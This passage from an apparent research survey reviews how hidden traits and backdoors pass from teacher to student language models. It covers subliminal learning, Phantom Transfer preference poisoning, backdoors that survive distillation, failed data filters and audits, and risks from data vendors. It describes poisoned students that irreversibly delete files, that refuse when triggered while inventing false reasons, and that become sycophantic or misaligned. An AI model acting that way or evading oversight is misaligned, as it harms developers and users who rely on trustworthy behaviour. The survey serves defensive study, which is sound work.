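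The theorem's guarantee is narrow, though. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as a statement about the first training step near the shared starting point. It doesn't ensure that thousands of later steps keep moving the student in the right direction, and a teacher that has moved far from the start may give a clear signal that the student can only partly recover. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies longer training in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and attributes the transfer to gradient alignment that persists beyond the first step.

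*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete explanation for language models. A system prompt such as "you love cats" acts much like a single steering vector, and the student learns a closely matching one. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers left the student with almost no preference for cats. The steering vector explanation also helps explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the original model never produced the preference, and training on the numbers didn't either.

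### How fragile is it?

Some evidence suggests that the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data is quite fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With one LoRA setting, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested under the same system prompt, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The figure for the untuned model was 8.9 percent. The effect weakened when the LoRA adapter was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only under low-rank training such as LoRA. If that held in general, a fine-tuning service that uses LoRA would be more exposed than a laboratory that updates the whole model.

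But it may not hold in general. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference while training every weight of Pythia-160M, a small model. They also tested whether transfer requires a shared starting point, more carefully than anyone before them, using families of models that differ only in starting weights, the order of pretraining data, or both.

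When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. Among those, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19 percent of students exceeded every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny. The exceptions can be large (one student's probability rose by 61 points), and the strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

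Tang and colleagues got a different result with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A fondness for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the explanation is that the student still had access to the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear", even though the text never mentioned bears. In a related version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the calculation eliminated most of the effect.

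Gisler and colleagues ran a test with ordinary prose, which is more typical training data for an assistant than numbers. They asked a GPT-4.1 nano that favored a particular animal to paraphrase sentences faithfully, used a second model to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning, and trained another GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The rise was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls.

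They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insult dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A reviewer who checked that dataset for bias would, if anything, suspect a bias against dolphins.

### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning in its original form would be of limited use to an attacker, who would have to compromise a close relative of the student model. Draganov and colleagues set out to remove that restriction. In their scenario, a laboratory fine-tunes a model on a standard instruction set, and an attacker wants the result to favour a chosen person or institution. The teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, wrote new answers to all 52,000 Alpaca prompts under a system prompt that told it to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The datasets appeared only to teach a model to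 answer briefly. Except in tests of dilution, the compromised teacher wrote every answer, so the poison rate was 100 percent.

The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each student answered about 50 variants of a question such as "name your favourite leader", and an answer counted as a success if it named the target. The attack success rate averaged 51 percent across 32 combinations of teacher, student and target. It averaged 0.25 percent for students trained on answers that the same teachers gave without the system prompt to love the target.

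Data from a Gemma teacher influenced a GPT student about as well as it influenced a Gemma student. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 80 percent of its answers and Gemma-3 in 62 percent. Data from a GPT-4.1 teacher had a much weaker effect across model families, with a GPT-4.1 student naming Catholicism in 96 percent of its answers but Gemma-3 in only 10 percent. GPT-4.1 also failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset for any student, possibly because its safety training kept it from adopting the role. Such training might offer some protection against an attacker who alters the generator's system prompt, but none against one who can retrain the generator.

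The team later tried three more students on 20,000 examples from the Gemma-3 teacher:

| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

All the clean-trained controls scored zero, so even Gemma-4's 6 percent is probably a real effect, although it is only three answers out of 50. The table doesn't show that any model is generally more robust than another. Qwen3 was the most affected by the Reagan data and the least affected by the Catholicism data. Gemma-4 barely responded to the Reagan data even though its teacher came from the same family. In a broader test with 30 public figures, larger Gemma-3 students tended to be more susceptible, but it was still hard to predict how well a particular figure would transfer. A developer therefore can't infer much from testing one target on one student.

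Using two teachers doesn't help if both are compromised. An equal mix of poisoned answers from Gemma and GPT-4.1 made GPT-4.1 Mini name Reagan in 22 percent of its replies, and Catholicism and the United Kingdom in 44 percent each. The team did not report what happens when only one teacher is compromised.

Phantom Transfer may not be the same phenomenon as the owls and the numbers, because it doesn't need the shared starting point that Cloud's theory relies on. When Draganov's team tried to reproduce the effect with steering vectors, the results were mostly below 20 percent, even though the team left in answers that openly praised the target. They tentatively suggest that all of these models learned similar associations in pretraining, so that any of them would associate certain word choices with Britain or Reagan. Some of these word choices are visible in the data. For example, when asked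 what people forget when planning a party, the pro-British teacher listed "bin liners", which a rewriting model changed to "trash bags". No such hints were visible in the number experiments.

### Eleven defences and four audits

But removing the visible hints was not enough. The team tested 11 defences that act on the data before training, including one that was really a control and deleted a random tenth of the examples. Some gave the defender unrealistic advantages. One gave GPT-5.1-mini a full description of the attack, including the target and the teacher, and asked it to flag suspicious examples. Another compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset, which no real developer would have.

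Neither flagged more than 6 percent of the examples. Averaged over all four students and all four targets, the attack success rate was 56 percent after the random deletions, 48 percent after the fully informed judge filtered the data, and 36 percent after a different model paraphrased every answer. Training on clean data gave a rate close to zero. The same judge had removed every poisoned example from an older backdoor dataset, so it was a competent filter but failed against this attack.

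The remaining five defences, tested on GPT-4.1 Mini, did little better. Four looked for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text. The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets. It reduced the Stalin attack to zero but left the others at 34 to 56 percent. With about 50 questions per test and usually a single training run for each condition, differences of about ten points between defences could easily be chance, but the gap between each defence's average and the clean result is too large for chance to explain easily.

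The team didn't formally test whether human reviewers would do better than the automated judges. They also tried only supervised fine-tuning, with short answers.

Audits of the finished model had mixed success. Asking the students directly about their favourite things and their loyalties worked best. A GPT-5 judge flagged the pro-Reagan students every time, compared with 30 percent of the time for an unpoisoned model. Working out what was wrong was harder, and the judge never mentioned Reagan when assessing the OLMo-2 student. A second method, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets it continue, gave inconsistent results. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, gave the poisoned GPT-4.1 a score of 6.5 out of 10 for needing attention and the unpoisoned model 6.4, and a version instructed to look for favouritism was no more reliable.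 The unpoisoned model was always a Gemma-3, which makes it a rather weak comparison for GPT-4.1. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, direct questions and supplied openings did much worse, and Petri still barely separated the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one.

### Percentage or count?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters, almost regardless of how much clean data surrounds them. With Phantom Transfer, the proportion of poisoned examples seemed to matter instead. In one experiment, the Phantom Transfer team trained Gemma-3 on a mix of clean answers and poisoned ones that favoured Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had the same poison rate of 40 percent.

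One plausible reason for the disagreement is that Souly's team studied backdoors. A clean example without the trigger doesn't contradict what the model has learned to do when the trigger is present. A general fondness for Catholicism affects the model's answers whether or not there is a trigger, so every clean answer trains the model against it. If so, a compromised generator is most dangerous when it writes the entire set, and a developer can weaken the attack by adding data from elsewhere. But the developer needs to trust the added data, and many developers generate data because they have little else.

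Open-ended prompts transmitted the preference far better than prompts with only a few reasonable answers. A compromised teacher probably has less influence when it writes solutions to arithmetic problems than when it writes stories.

A compromised model may be able to do harm by selecting training data, without writing any. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which a model selected pairs from an existing preference dataset. Training on those pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. A developer who uses one model to filter another's output could therefore be harmed if either model is compromised.

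### From favourite animals to dangerous behaviour

Most of these traits are simple preferences, such as naming Reagan as a favourite leader. That would be a nuisance, or a scandal if a foreign government had arranged it, but it does not show that a teacher can pass on behaviour that does serious harm. Draganov and colleagues went a little further, though still only with claims that the model makes about itself. They made Llama-3.1-8B claim to be conscious in 56 percent of answers, against 16 percent after clean training, and claim to be smarter than people or other models in 100 percent, against 10 percent.

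Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in a narrow area, such as medical advice, then used them to train students that started from the same model. The training requests were harmless, and for the ordinary ones a separate model removed any teacher answers that looked misaligned. The table gives the percentage of a Llama-3.1-8B student's answers that were coherent but misaligned. The original model scored 6.7 percent and the teachers averaged 83.3 percent.

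| How the student learns | Ordinary requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| It imitates the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| It writes answers and the teacher scores each word | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| It matches the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics examples again transferred much less misalignment, even though the students saw about six times as many of them, but they did transfer some. In one variant, the training text was the official solutions to the problems, and the misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities. The students still scored 21.8 percent. Inspecting the text could not have revealed a problem, because the text was genuine. Conversely, training a misaligned student with an aligned teacher brought it back almost to the original model's level.

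Compromised synthetic data can lead an agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting files, which is more serious than giving a bad answer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to prefer destructive actions, had it plan 400 routine jobs such as listing directories, and discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete" or "purge". They trained the student only on the remaining plans. Given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

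Part of that increase would have occurred without the teacher's tendency to delete, since students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also reached 16.4 percent. The training had apparently taught them to commit to an action at once. The fairer test lets the agent investigate first and runs its commands in a simulated system. In that test, the student of the deletion-prone teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model and 11.2 percent for the student of a teacher trained in the same format to take reversible actions.

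The results varied widely from run to run, with three repetitions of the main experiment giving 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. The 8.8 percent result rose to 27.8 percent after a model that audited the data removed one more plan, a change that reflects noise more than the effect of that plan. Students rarely destroyed anything when the task explicitly prohibited it. On a realistic benchmark of terminal tasks, where the trait was a habit of giving everyone full access to a file, the student did this first in only 2 of 26 tasks.

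In *Mechanist* (2026), a student model trained only on safe laboratory advice from an unsafe teacher model gave unsafe responses to 48.6 percent of laboratory questions that combined text and images. The rate was 20.3 percent for the untuned model and 18.3 percent for a student of a normal teacher.

Harmful tendencies can therefore pass through data that looks harmless, at least between copies of one model. There is much less evidence that a dangerous trait can pass from one model family to another, which would worry a developer most. Dang and colleagues tested this with a Llama teacher and a Qwen student. The student's average rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2 to 25.5 percent, but in one of the three runs it fell to 3.6 percent. The evidence that Phantom Transfer works across families is far stronger, but its team used it to transfer opinions and self-descriptions, to models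 that received no further training.

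## Which behaviours does a student copy from a backdoored teacher?

A teacher's preference for owls or Catholicism shows up in almost everything it writes, so a student can learn it from thousands of examples. But a backdoored teacher behaves normally until the trigger appears. A developer could train a student on the teacher's answers to 50,000 ordinary questions, none of which contains the trigger. Through the teacher, the attacker would have written every answer, yet the dataset might contain nothing malicious. Whether the student still inherits the backdoor depends on what the developer copies from the teacher and where the prompts came from.

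### What the student gets to see

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks a token. Let x be the prompt, y_t the token at position t of the answer, and c_t the context at that position (the prompt plus the answer so far). The teacher gives token a the probability q(a | c_t), and the student gives it p(a | c_t). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes several ways to bring p closer to q, three of which matter here.

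The simplest uses sampled text. The teacher writes an answer and the student trains to reproduce it:

L_text = −Σ_t log p(y_t | c_t), where the teacher wrote y

The developer can instead record the teacher's probabilities for every token at every position, and train the student to match them all:

L_prob = Σ_t Σ_a q(a | c_t) log [ q(a | c_t) / p(a | c_t) ], usually where the teacher wrote y

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

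In on-policy distillation, the teacher uses its own probabilities to score an answer that the student wrote:

L_on = Σ_t Σ_a p(a | c_t) log [ p(a | c_t) / q(a | c_t) ], where the student wrote y

This common version also reverses the KL divergence, so the student's probabilities are the weights. The method is on-policy because the student wrote the text, not because the divergence is reversed.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the models are about to begin an answer to a harmless question:

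| | "Here" | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (q) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Student (p) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

With sampled text, the teacher will probably write "Here", and the loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.511. That example doesn't show that the teacher is four times as likely as the student to start with an apology. The student can learn this only from the 4 percent of answers that begin with "Sorry", where the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.605.

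With token probabilities, the loss is 0.365 − 0.112 + 0.055 = 0.308, with one term per token. The last term comes from "Sorry" and appears in every example, whatever the teacher wrote.

In on-policy distillation, the loss is −0.243 + 0.730 − 0.014 = 0.473. Most of it comes from "Sure", which the student overuses. "Sorry" contributes little because the student almost never generates it.

With unlimited samples, L_text and L_prob would push the student in the same direction, since their averages differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. But real datasets are finite, so a token that the teacher gives a probability of one in 10,000 may never appear in the text, even though it is in the recorded probabilities every time.

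A developer can get text from any hosted model, but the other two methods need the teacher's probabilities, which in practice often means holding its weights. On-policy distillation is popular with large developers because it takes little compute for what it achieves. According to Song and Zheng, the Qwen3 team spent 1,800 GPU-hours on it for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the compute used to build the teacher. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and led to a lower score on a mathematics test. DeepSeek-V4's developers used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten specialist models into one. A company that trains its own teachers is less exposed than one that downloads them, but poisoned data from a vendor could still put a backdoor in one of its teachers.

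### A total share with almost no poison

Suppose a trigger phrase appears by chance in one in a million ordinary prompts. A set of 50,000 prompts would then produce 0.05 triggered answers on average, so there is about a 5 percent chance that the set contains any. The attacker's share of the training data is 100 percent, but the expected poison rate, meaning the share of answers that show the malicious behaviour, is 0.0001 percent.

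If the backdoor were less precise and the teacher also misbehaved on one in a thousand prompts without the trigger, the training set would contain about 50 malicious answers. The student could learn from them to misbehave occasionally, but not to misbehave when the trigger appears, so they wouldn't help the attacker much. A reviewer might also notice them.

A compromised teacher writes only the answers, whereas a customer or a vendor can also write the triggered prompts. The teacher's poison rate therefore depends on somebody else's prompts, unless the attacker can tamper with those too. Phantom Transfer did not have this problem when its preference was unconditional, so no trigger was needed.

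### Selective transfer

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared what a student copies from a teacher's text with what it copies from the teacher's output probabilities. They trained two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma model they call Gemma-4B, to refuse ordinary requests whenever a trigger was present. They poisoned half of the roughly 1,000 training examples for each teacher. The teachers then refused 98.5 to 100 percent of triggered requests.

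The students were clean copies of the same models, or smaller models from the same families. They trained on 3,000 teacher outputs, either answers to ordinary questions or continued number sequences, and never saw an example of the backdoor. The team tested four triggers. The one that transferred best followed a method that De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) had published in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. With that trigger and the ordinary questions, the students refused this share of triggered requests:

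| Student | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Across all four triggers and both kinds of data, students trained on text refused an average of 1.7 percent of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2 percent for the untouched models. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.5 percent. These students copied less of the backdoor from number sequences than from ordinary questions, refusing an average of 9.9 and 31.0 percent respectively.

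A poison rate does not describe this attack well, because the text behind the 85.5 percent result contained no malicious answers. The student learned the backdoor from the probabilities that the developer had recorded alongside the text.

The measured attack success rate also depended on how the researchers detected refusals. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, but no student ever reproduced it exactly, so a search for that sentence would have given every student an attack success rate of zero. The students refused in their own words, and the researchers detected this with a GPT-4o-mini judge, which agreed with human labels on 98 percent of a sample of 50. Some students made up a reason for refusing. One declined to write a database query, claiming that the trigger word wasn't valid in the query language, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary caution about a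 malformed request.

Training on the teacher's text may also have passed on a little of the refusal behaviour. On triggered prompts, the original Qwen3-1.7B gave each token of the refusal sentence a typical probability of under 1 percent. After training on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions, this rose to about 11 percent. The increase was far too small to change what the model did, and it could simply be an effect of training on that sort of text, since there were no students of a clean teacher for comparison.

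The same team also tested a much broader change than a backdoor by training teachers on questions from two science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and then distilling them into students on data that contained no test questions. Training on answers to ordinary questions raised the students' average GPQA score by 4.8 points, whether they learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities. Training on number sequences raised it by 3.2 points through text and 1.9 through probabilities.

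The GPQA result is weaker than it looks. The test has 198 questions, so 4.8 points is about ten questions per student, and most conditions had only one training run. Training a Qwen3-0.6B student on the text of a teacher's number sequences raised its GPQA score by 2.0 points when the teacher had never trained on GPQA and by 3.5 points when it had, a difference of three questions.

ARC-Challenge gives better evidence, at least for Qwen. The same small student's score rose from 50 percent to 57.3 percent after training on text from the ARC-trained teacher, and to 56.3 percent when that text was only numbers. Its score fell slightly in both cases when the teacher had not trained on ARC. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, perhaps because they were already 78 and 89 percent. The ARC teacher had trained on different questions from those in the test, so it probably passed on some skill at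 answering such questions rather than the answers themselves.

A plausible explanation for the contrast is that training on a science test shifts a model's probabilities in many contexts, so samples of its text carry some of the shift. Training in a backdoor leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged when the trigger is absent. The students trained on probabilities must have learned from the small change that remained.

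### Building a backdoor that survives

De Muri and colleagues had found that older backdoors transferred little to students, even when the students learned from token probabilities. They took six backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B, all meant to answer harmful requests when triggered, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 7B using the Alpaca prompts. When tested on 300 harmful requests, the students gave harmful answers to between 0.7 and 5.7 percent with the trigger, and between 1.3 and 4.3 percent without it.

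Five of those teachers were weak tests of whether a student copies a backdoor, because their own attack success rates were only 10 to 37 percent. The sixth, the poisoned assistant that Rando and Tramèr had released, is a better test. It gave harmful answers to 93.3 percent of triggered requests, and its student did so for 2 percent.

De Muri and colleagues concluded that these backdoors failed to transfer because their triggers rarely occur in ordinary prompts. They then built a backdoor designed to transfer. Their attacker controls the teacher's training and can guess which public dataset a developer is likely to use for distillation, but doesn't alter that dataset. The table shows how often students produced the target behaviour with and without the trigger after distillation on Alpaca. The target behaviour was a harmful answer in one version of the attack and a reply in French in the other.

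| Teacher → student | Harmful answers, with / without trigger | French replies, with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% / 1.9% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred cleanly to every student, including one from another company. The harmful backdoor transferred cleanly only in the two Llama pairs. The Mistral student became less safe equally with and without the trigger, so it didn't inherit the backdoor. The Qwen student inherited a partial backdoor, but also a general loss of safety that any ordinary test would catch.

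The highest clear result for harmful answers was 59.9 percent with the trigger, compared with 6.4 percent without it. It came from a student trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, after the attacker had prepared for three possible datasets.

Mansurov and colleagues got 41.5 to 46 percent from Gemma-4B with ordinary triggers, while De Muri and colleagues got almost nothing. The target behaviour may explain the gap. A safety-trained student can already refuse, so it needs little further training to refuse more often, whereas giving a harmful answer goes against its earlier training. The studies also used different models and teachers of different strength, so comparing them can't show whether the target behaviour caused the gap.

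### When the student writes the text

On-policy distillation transmits backdoors well if some of the prompts contain the trigger, even though no text from the teacher enters the training data.

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, imagined a developer who uses a safe-looking teacher to make a student safer. The teacher refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. The developer has 1,000 clean prompts, plus 10 to 100 with the trigger added, and no malicious answers. All of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family. After eight passes over the prompts, the students gave harmful answers to this share of triggered harmful requests:

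| Triggered prompts | 3B → 3B | 7B → 7B | 3B → 1.5B | 7B → 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 66.1% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 73.7% | 82.7% | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 74.0% | 98.4% | 52.3% |

Without the trigger, the 3B model gave harmful answers to 33 percent of harmful requests before distillation and 3.5 percent after distillation with 30 triggered prompts. A standard safety test would therefore have shown a large improvement, even though the model now had a backdoor.

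Students needed fewer triggered prompts when they trained for longer. With 10 triggered prompts, the 3B student went from 2.4 percent after eight passes to about 67 percent after 16, and the 7B student reached 27 percent. The students with larger teachers stayed near zero with 10 triggered prompts, but with 30, the 1.5B student reached 81 percent by the sixteenth pass.

The length of training seems to affect the attack success rate separately from the student's number of exposures to the trigger. Ten triggered prompts over 12 passes and 30 over four passes both give 120 exposures, but the 3B student's attack success rate was 44.7 percent in the first case and 2.2 percent in the second.

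Luo and colleagues suggest a reason, which the three-token example helps to explain. To save computation, their main method compares teacher and student only on the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. When a safe student gets a harmful request, it is likely to refuse, so the words that would begin a harmful answer may not be among the 16. The teacher then can't make those words more likely directly, but it still makes the refusal less likely, which gradually frees up probability for other words. Once a harmful opening enters the 16, the teacher raises its probability directly. Consistent with this, the agreement between teacher and student on triggered prompts rose slowly for eight passes and then faster, along with the attack success rate.

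Scoring only the single token that the student wrote slowed the copying of the backdoor. For the 1.5B student with 50 triggered prompts, attack success after ten passes was near zero with this method and about 70 percent with the 16-token method. By the sixteenth pass, attack success with single-token scoring had reached 80 percent. Capping how strongly any one score could affect the student reduced that to 20 percent, but the cap also mostly just delayed the attack, and in one 3B run its benefit had almost disappeared by the twelfth pass.

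In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), Fu, Zheng and colleagues needed a smaller proportion of triggered prompts and only one pass over about 10,000 prompts. With around 50 triggered prompts (0.5 percent), attack success was between 31.7 and 71.7 percent across four pairs of models, the largest of which was a 32-billion-parameter teacher with an 8-billion-parameter student. The backdoor still transferred when every harmful answer that the student wrote during training was discarded, so the teacher's probabilities on the student's harmless answers were enough to transfer it.

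Fu and colleagues also ran the three forms of distillation side by side, with 2 percent of the prompts triggered and Llama-3.2-3B as both teacher and student:

| Method | Harmful answers with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Token probabilities on fixed text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| On-policy | 89.2% | 15.8% |

The figures varied by roughly ten points between runs, so the gap between text and fixed probabilities means little, but the on-policy result is probably higher than both. Sampled text transferred the backdoor here, but transferred almost none of it in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues. The most likely reason is that this teacher was asked triggered questions and wrote malicious answers to them, which makes the attack ordinary data poisoning at a rate of about 2 percent. The earlier students avoided the backdoor only because nobody triggered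 it while the teacher was writing their training text.

A student may learn a backdoor from malicious answers in its training set whether or not a teacher wrote them. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, gave students from three model families data in which 5 percent of the prompts contained a trigger for a fixed refusal. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. Only a half-billion-parameter Qwen student needed the teacher. Studies that omit this comparison may describe a backdoor as inherited when the student would have learned it without the teacher.

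### Controlling the prompts but not the teacher

Both on-policy attacks combined a bad teacher with bad prompts. Fu and colleagues assume that the developer takes the prompts from a public collection, or from a set the teacher's publisher supplies with the model. A developer who writes the prompts privately, or collects them from a source the attacker can't reach, removes the bad prompts from that attack. That seems a more realistic protection than searching borrowed prompts for triggers, since a triggered prompt can be an innocent question containing an ordinary word, with no malicious answer beside it to reveal the trigger.

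How far private prompts help depends on what else the developer takes from the teacher. If it is only text, a backdoor with a rare trigger will probably be left behind, although a general preference may well come through. If it is token probabilities, the backdoor can transfer without a single triggered prompt. Private prompts still make that harder. In the Llama 3 experiments of De Muri and colleagues, an attacker who had prepared for Alpaca got 23.9 percent when the developer used Alpaca, but 7.8 percent when the developer used ShareGPT and 8.9 percent with a set of coding tasks. (Without the trigger, those two students gave harmful answers a little over 2 percent of the time.)

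The developer's training settings also affect how well the backdoor transfers, and good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't show that those settings are safe. When De Muri and colleagues trained the Llama 3 student with LoRA, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the attack success rate from 22.9 to 48.2 percent. The student's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 60 to 58 percent.

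A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can also use them to look for possible triggers in prompts. Fu and colleagues reworded uncommon words in each prompt and checked whether the teacher's probabilities changed more than a harmless change of wording should cause. If they did, the student trained on the probabilities for the reworded prompt. This cut attack success from 89.2 to 15 percent but made the student somewhat less capable. It scored 71 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 78 percent under a looser setting that left attack success at 40 percent. The team designed the method around the kind of trigger it had used, so a different kind might get past it.

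Testing the student with the teacher's trigger can also miss a backdoor, and the developer is unlikely to know that trigger anyway. Sumit and colleagues found that their Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, while the students responded only when it came at the end. A tester who put it in the middle would have missed the student's backdoor.

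## What could a malicious data vendor do?

A data vendor may write the prompts, the answers and the grading rules, so it can put a trigger in the prompts itself. An attacker who has only compromised the teacher must rely on the trigger appearing by chance in prompts that someone else chose.

### What developers buy

Vendors sell at least five products for post-training, and a sole supplier has a different kind of power over each:

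| Product | How the developer uses it | What a sole supplier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The model learns to imitate them | The exact wording of every answer |
| Preference labels | They train a reward model, or the assistant itself through DPO | Which of two answers counts as better |
| Expert answers | They serve as an answer key for scoring the model | What counts as correct |
| Grading rubrics | Another model marks answers against them | Which qualities earn points |
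| Environments | The model acts in them and learns from its score | The tasks, the result of each action and often the score |

An environment is a simulated workplace for reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* defines it as including the task, the software through which the model acts, and the grading rubric. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes one with copies of Google's office applications full of business documents. The model must work out an oil-tanker company's maximum liability under a particular statute, and a rubric lists what a good answer should contain.

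A rubric can do harm through what it leaves out, even if everything in it is true. Suppose a hospital software firm buys one that gives points for the right diagnosis, the right dose and a short answer, but none for checking what other medicines the patient takes. A doctor who reviewed the rubric might agree with every line, but a model trained on those scores would tend to drop the check, because it adds length and earns no points.

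### Who the suppliers are

A few vendors serve many of the leading laboratories. Mercor, mentioned earlier as a customer of Thinking Machines, recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors to produce training data. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Surge AI, a competitor, has reached $1.2 billion in revenue and works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to *Inside the Secret Labs Where AI Learns to Work* (The Neuron, 2026). Scale AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

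These figures don't measure market share, but they show that competing laboratories use the same suppliers. The overlap also crosses borders. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises an investigation that linked nine American vendors, including Mercor and Surge, to work for Chinese laboratories. It also cites a Forbes report that some vendors offer standardised datasets to several buyers. One corrupted dataset of this kind could be used to train several companies' models.

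A single vendor can supply enough material for a whole training stage. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks, which the company used to post-train an open-weight Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1 to 27.3 percent. This was Mercor's own demonstration, and the large laboratories say little about who writes their data, so it is hard to know whether any of them depends on one vendor for an entire subject.

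One vendor may also supply several stages of a model's development. Mercor already sold training data and evaluations of finished models when it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments, in July 2026. If the same vendor supplies the answers used in training and the questions used in the final evaluation, a model that has learned the vendor's mistakes will score well.

Spending on RL environments seems to have grown quickly, though estimates differ widely. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year.

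### A hostile company, a hostile worker or a break-in

A malicious vendor controls every file it delivers, its own quality checks, and any samples it shows to buyers. It also has the most to lose, because a company that gets 90% of its revenue from AI developers would probably not survive being caught sabotaging one of them. That deterrent is weaker for a company created to carry out the attack, or one under pressure from a government.

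A hostile worker usually controls much less of the data than a hostile vendor. If 1,000 contractors contribute equally, each writes 0.1 percent of the delivery, and both the vendor and the buyer may check it. But vendors rely heavily on contractors. Mercor pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子.

An intruder who can alter the vendor's files, not just read them, could change the whole delivery after the vendor has finished checking it. Unlike a hostile company, the vendor in this case is a victim and has good reason to help, for example by comparing the delivery with its backups.

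### Deciding which answer is better

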